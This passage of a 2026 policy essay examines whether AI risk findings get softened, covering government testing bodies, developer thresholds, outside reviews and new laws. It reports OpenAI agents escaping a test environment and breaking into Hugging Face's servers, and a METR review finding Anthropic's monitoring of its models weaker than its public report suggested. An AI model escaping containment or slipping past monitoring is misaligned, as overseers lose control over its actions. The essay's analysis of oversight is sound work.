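Members of both parties complained in separate letters about different problems. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 3 August five Democratic senators asked how the administration decided which models to restrict. They wanted an unclassified answer but did not ask the administration to publish test results.

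On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports, the deleted web page and the changes of director. Khanna wrote in the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. In July, Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* only that Fall had resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre.

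That autumn Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change of name did not obviously affect what the centre could publish.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The story reported critics' fears that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but gave no example of a changed finding.

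### What the centre still published

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, because NIST lists several later publications on its website:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | Abilities, security and safeguards |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, a Chinese model | Cyber abilities, tested jointly with Britain |
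| After 14 August | GLM-5.3, a Chinese model | Assessment of Z.ai's next release |
| October | Incidents during training and testing | Ten voluntary practices for developers |
| 24 November | Uplift | Draft advice on measuring it |

NIST's list contains no recent assessment devoted to an American model. This gap predates the June instruction, since the last such assessment listed is a joint test with Britain from before the centre was renamed in 2025. The centre has since published some information about American models by using them for comparison. For example, it judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

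An innocent explanation for this difference is that American companies share unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model and publish the results. Even so, the public sees mostly reports in which foreign models trail American ones. In May, for example, the centre found that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such findings may well be true, but an American administration would also like to hear them.

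The centre's recent reports also omit tests of whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda or censor their answers. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had called for such research and for its publication "as appropriate". CAISI gave the scope of its full report on GLM-5.2 as capabilities, security and safeguards. Khanna cited press reports that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda. This could be restricted circulation if staff ran the tests and their superiors withheld the results, but not if staff had stopped running them, because there would then be no finding to soften.

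### Secrecy and closeness to power

There is a strong case for keeping some results secret. A detailed report could show criminals which model to use or how to get round its safeguards. Testers may also need secret information about weapons or flaws in government computers, and could not publish a test that revealed it.

The case is weaker for overall scores on models already on sale, because attackers can try those models themselves. It also doesn't explain why the centre could publish reports on the cyber abilities of Chinese open-weight models, which no company can recall. The centre may have been able to do so because the reports warn American businesses about software they might otherwise install, or because they embarrass a rival.

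Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that such ties could bring the centre more attention and money. Suppose a centre without close ties reports all ten dangers it finds, but officials act on only two. A centre close to the president might report only five of the ten but persuade officials to act on four. Closeness could therefore do more good even if it led to some softening. But companies and foreign governments, which might also have acted, would hear about five dangers instead of ten.

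The centre's small part in the June dispute gives this argument some support, since its independence had not brought it much influence. However, the White House could listen to the centre more without supervising it.

### Documented causes and feared ones

The evidence supports some of the worries about the American centre much better than others:

| Possible cause of softening | Evidence in 2026 |
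|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | Press reports of an instruction to pause public assessments, with security as the stated reason |
| Removal of officials | Burns lost the post within days, reportedly because of a past employer and not because of a finding |
| Dependence on companies | Companies choose whether to cooperate, but no known result changed because of this |
| Political editing of findings | Critics fear it, without a known case |
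| Self-censorship | The conditions for it exist, but no staff member has publicly described it |

If the Journal's sources are right, the June instruction limited what the public could learn. It counts as softening only if officials gave it because the findings were unwelcome, and the evidence does not establish that. Nobody has published drafts like the IMF's, or a memo like WHO's of June 2014, in which an official recommends silence to avoid giving offence.

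The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would define the centre's duties in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political influence. But a legal duty to test models would not by itself require the centre to publish the results, so the bill would also need to specify who may withhold a report and on what grounds.

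### Britain's institute

The American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it adds half of a two-year government loan to the American total. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

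The British institute, AISI, also publishes more about American models than the American centre does. In 2026 it published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that ranked the model among the strongest it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It has also published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety testing of their mid-2026 models, they listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found.

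Greater legal independence does not explain these differences. The British institute is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers and also relies on companies for early access. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute has published despite this closeness to government.

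British ministers may have less reason to object to poor test results. The leading models belong mostly to American and Chinese companies, so these results rarely embarrass Britain's government or harm its largest industries. A harder test would come if the institute found that a model already used in British public services was unsafe. The institute also has a motive to stay on good terms with American companies, since they could stop giving it early access to their models.

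### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report* assesses AI risks by reviewing research instead of testing models. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments and a few international organizations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts decide what to write. Governments can remove a sentence from the IPCC's summaries by refusing to approve it, but they have no such power over this report. The British institute provides the report's secretariat, which gives the British government a practical role in producing it.

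The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026, although it had commented on drafts. Because governments don't approve the text, a government that dislikes the report can't weaken it but can easily disown it. The report also relies on published research, so it can't use any results that national testing bodies keep secret.

The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and its annual report is meant to inform policy without recommending any. The UN secretary-general proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, so governments influence who writes the report but do not approve it line by line. Governments also excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work, so even a frank report cannot assess some of the gravest dangers.

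In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American government objected to the UN having such a role. The panel had not yet written anything, so the two countries were opposing the institution rather than a particular warning.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Governments did issue some blunt warnings about AI in 2026. In June, allied intelligence agencies warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. But they did not name any AI company, and a warning about AI in general may be easier to issue than one about a particular firm's model.

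A more specific warning came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms. They have also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how long the public waited.

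This secrecy is better justified than most, because naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look before anyone could replace it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other discoveries in detail. One weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. Anthropic therefore disclosed more when disclosure was fairly safe, as one would expect if its purpose was to prevent harm.

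The December warning could also be useful without the details. The companies and the government told organizations to move to newer encryption standards, which are based on different mathematics, and an organization can start that move without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old methods. By contrast, a finance minister who hears that some unnamed bank is weak has no obvious remedy.

Official statements differed in how alarming they sounded. On 2 December the NSA called the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

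Three institutions wrote the calmer text and a single author wrote the stronger one, which fits the idea that consensus drafting weakens warnings. But both statements could be true, because a spy agency might record secret messages now and decode them later, even if nobody can yet break into ordinary bank accounts.

The mixed messages unsettled markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort by the government and the companies to calm people. Officials who want to prevent panic may understate a danger, or they may correct an exaggerated fear. Outsiders cannot judge which happened here without the technical findings.

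These bodies can compare the companies' public statements with their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies also moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and said their critical systems would finish sooner.

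## AI developers' judgements of their own models

The first people to judge how dangerous an AI model is usually work for the company that built it. The largest developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. If staff find that a model has crossed one, the company that pays their salaries may have to delay the release, spend more on security or turn customers away.

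### Who decides

Under Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. They send the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from both only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from its rivals' models. With each new model, Anthropic also publishes a system card, a long account of its tests and its judgement on each threshold.

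In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set two levels of danger, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, Google sets an alert level on its tests somewhat below the dangerous level, so that the alarm should go off before a model reaches the dangerous level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
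|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Who can object | Staff, in comments or anonymous reports; the Trust, by requesting an outside review | Staff, through a complaints policy; the board, which can reverse a decision | Members of the councils |
| What the public sees | System cards and redacted Risk Reports | System cards | Model cards and reports on the framework's tests |

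In the ordinary case, nobody outside the company has to agree with the finding.

### Where judgement comes in

Anthropic describes most of its thresholds in words. The lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a known weapon and cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, covers a model that could "functionally substitute" for the few experts whose skills are needed to develop a new weapon. Two honest scientists could disagree about whether the same results show that a model meets either description.

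Until October 2024, Anthropic relied more on tests chosen in advance. It dropped this approach, arguing that such tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold. Staff then had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company but lets it choose its evidence after seeing the results. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests a compromise in which developers would commit beforehand to several lower levels, each triggering a response.

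Staff also have discretion when they can't rule out a danger. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had crossed CB-1, and it treated the model as if it had. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but concluded that the model had not crossed it. If staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed CB-2, they can truthfully say that it probably hasn't. But with the costs in the dam example, even a 5% chance would justify a warning. Readers can't tell from a yes-or-no finding whether the chance is high enough to justify one.

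Developers can also revise the thresholds. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that offsetting a slowdown does not count as doubling, because it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved this year without AI, and AI tools kept it level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress was twice as fast as it would otherwise have been.

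This clarification mattered in November, when Anthropic found that its newest model was below the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cited an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. If METR was comparing progress with what it would have been without AI, both its estimate and Anthropic's finding could be right. But if Anthropic's threshold had used that comparison, the company would have almost reached it.

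In a larger revision in February 2026, Anthropic turned some measures it had promised to take by itself into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Because a finding now commits the company to less, staff have less reason to avoid it, which could make Anthropic's findings more candid but also makes them less useful.

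### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser ones, and organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help, either on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which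 ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

A tool that does 15 days' work in two greatly helps a research team, including a malicious one, but it does not replace a leading specialist if the resulting plans probably wouldn't work. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. But he wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind, and he doubted that its method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

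Gradual improvement can also be hard to catch. If each new model is 15% more capable than the last, staff may report a modest gain that falls short of the threshold every time, even though capability doubles over five models.

The tests also depend heavily on people's impressions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, found that Anthropic based most of its decision about Mythos 5.1 on exercises with human participants. These exercises can capture skills that automated tests miss, but raters may disagree widely. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

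One exercise with Mythos 5.1 gave some support to the view that the model could replace experts. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. However, CB-2 requires matching one of the world's leading experts, which is harder than matching a specialist with a doctorate.

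### A threshold that moved

The history of CB-2 raises more doubt than the November decision does. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers to develop new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic changed the wording shortly before it released Mythos 5:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did or found |
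|---|---|
| 26 May | Revised CB-2, which now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| June | Judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards |
| August | Reported that its models might significantly help such attackers but did not meet the new threshold |
| September | Judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 |
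| November | Judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 |

In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It described the danger in words very close to those it had just removed from the threshold, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the danger it was worried about. That is plausible, because a good research assistant could significantly help almost any team of scientists without making a new weapon likely. Anthropic also restricted risky biology research on Mythos 5 and 5.1 more tightly than CB-1 required. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company later, in August, cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, to reduce false alarms, but kept its restrictions on fields such as virology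 and toxicology.

The rewording also affected whether Anthropic had to warn governments. When a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic's policy requires it, among other measures, to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. This obligation does not apply if the company finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, even if it uses the extra safeguards anyway.

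Anthropic's rewording of the threshold is not a clear case of softening, because the company published the evidence that its models could significantly help attackers. The timing of the change raises suspicion, which would be stronger if internal messages showed that staff expected Mythos 5 to cross the old threshold, and weaker if staff had proposed the new wording before testing the model.

### METR's reviews

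Outside reviewers can check some of these judgements. In early 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

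On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July. Anthropic had recently raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, which suggests that it does not always soften its findings.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This is less reassuring because models are improving quickly. METR also called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

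Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have been more reassured than readers of the full one. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help somebody exploit it. METR avoided this danger by telling the public that the withheld examples suggested weaker monitoring, without revealing the details. The IMF could do something similar with its confidential presentations to ministers.

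Some redactions matter less. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers wrote that the redacted information was not important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. People within the company's governance judge whether each condition is met, so a lenient finding on the threshold can also remove the requirement for an outsider to check that finding. The Trust can request a review at any time but had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web.

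Anthropic has also reduced the number of employees who can compare the two versions. Since July, its policy has required it to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. The rest now receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

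### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

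The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

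Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. If OpenAI usually gives a warning to employees who share equally sensitive information with, say, a business partner, the researchers' account becomes more plausible.

The researchers feared that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may avoid telling an evaluator anything that might be sensitive. The dismissals could not have changed METR's investigation, which was already published, but they could affect what staff tell the next evaluator. No public evidence yet shows that anyone at OpenAI has changed an assessment or stayed silent as a result.

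Anthropic has promised in its policy to protect staff who report violations and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These promises reduce the risk of speaking out, but employees may still doubt them because the company decides whether it has kept them.

### The gain from sounding dangerous

A developer may also profit from exaggerating the danger of its own model. A model that can break into computers is probably very good at programming, so a warning about it can serve as an advertisement. The warning may attract investors, or persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

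Anthropic at first withheld the original Mythos model from the public. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to be held back in this way. OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 proved unfounded, although he thought they had been reasonable at the time. He considered the case for withholding Mythos much stronger, because the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

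Describing a model as dangerous can also hurt its developer, as the Commerce Department's order against two of Anthropic's models suggests. A warning is more credible when the developer delays a release and gives up sales because of it. It is less credible if the developer publicizes the danger while selling the model at a high price to selected customers.

The two incentives may affect different claims. A developer looks skilled when it says its model is powerful, but not when it says it can't control the model, so one would expect companies to exaggerate what their models can do and understate weaknesses in their safeguards. A company might even stress an ability at a product launch and then judge the same ability to be just below the threshold that would require action.

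### Which bias is stronger?

The evidence so far only loosely fits this expectation. METR's October review suggests that Anthropic's public report made its monitoring look better than it was. But Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, which did not flatter the company. The National Security Agency treated the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December as a significant threat, which gives some outside support to Anthropic's claims about its models' abilities.

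A better test would be to have outsiders with the same access estimate the danger before they see the company's answer. If neither side were biased, the company's estimate should be lower about half the time. If it were lower in at least nine of ten independent cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a result only about 1% of the time. The outsiders themselves would have to be unbiased, which is doubtful if they hope for more work from the company.

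Researchers could also check whether developers tend to make their thresholds easier or harder to cross. If developers revise thresholds honestly, some revisions should make a threshold easier to cross just as a model approaches it. Anthropic's changes in May and July 2026 each made a threshold harder to cross or confirmed a narrow reading of it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic has also added new thresholds over the years. Anonymous staff surveys, like those Mühleisen proposed for the IMF, would also help.

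### Laws and auditors

Some outside checks are already in force, and others are due soon:

| Check | Main requirements | Cause of softening it addresses | Cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; don't retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities | Delay and fear of dismissal | Vague thresholds |
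| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Delay | Self-censorship before anything has gone wrong |
| The EU's AI Act and whistleblower rules | Report serious incidents without undue delay; protect people who report violations | Restricted circulation and fear of retaliation | Lenient judgements that break no rule |
| Outside auditors at six companies, due by 31 December 2026 | Accept outside checks on internal controls | Managers who ignore their own procedures | Auditors' dependence on the companies that hire them |

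California's law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule could deter a developer from publishing a finding that its own staff think is wrong, but it would be hard to use against one that chose the more comfortable of two defensible interpretations.

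The California whistleblower protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to deal with it. The list excludes private evaluators such as METR, so this provision alone might not help a researcher whose employer objects to what they told an evaluator.

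New York has a general labour law that protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. The incident rules in New York and California are more useful after an incident than when staff are deciding whether one might happen. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident concerns actual death, injury or catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

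The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Developers that follow its code of practice also send the regulator a report on each model, so officials can see evidence that the public can't. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has also covered people who report violations of the AI Act, but an employee who thinks a colleague has been too optimistic about a model may have no violation to report.

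Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

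Auditors could compare internal drafts with published findings, but they will be less useful if they only check that a company followed its own rules. Anthropic already promises an outside compliance review of this kind about once a year. The reviewer could confirm that the board had approved the new wording of CB-2 without having to ask whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold under the old wording.
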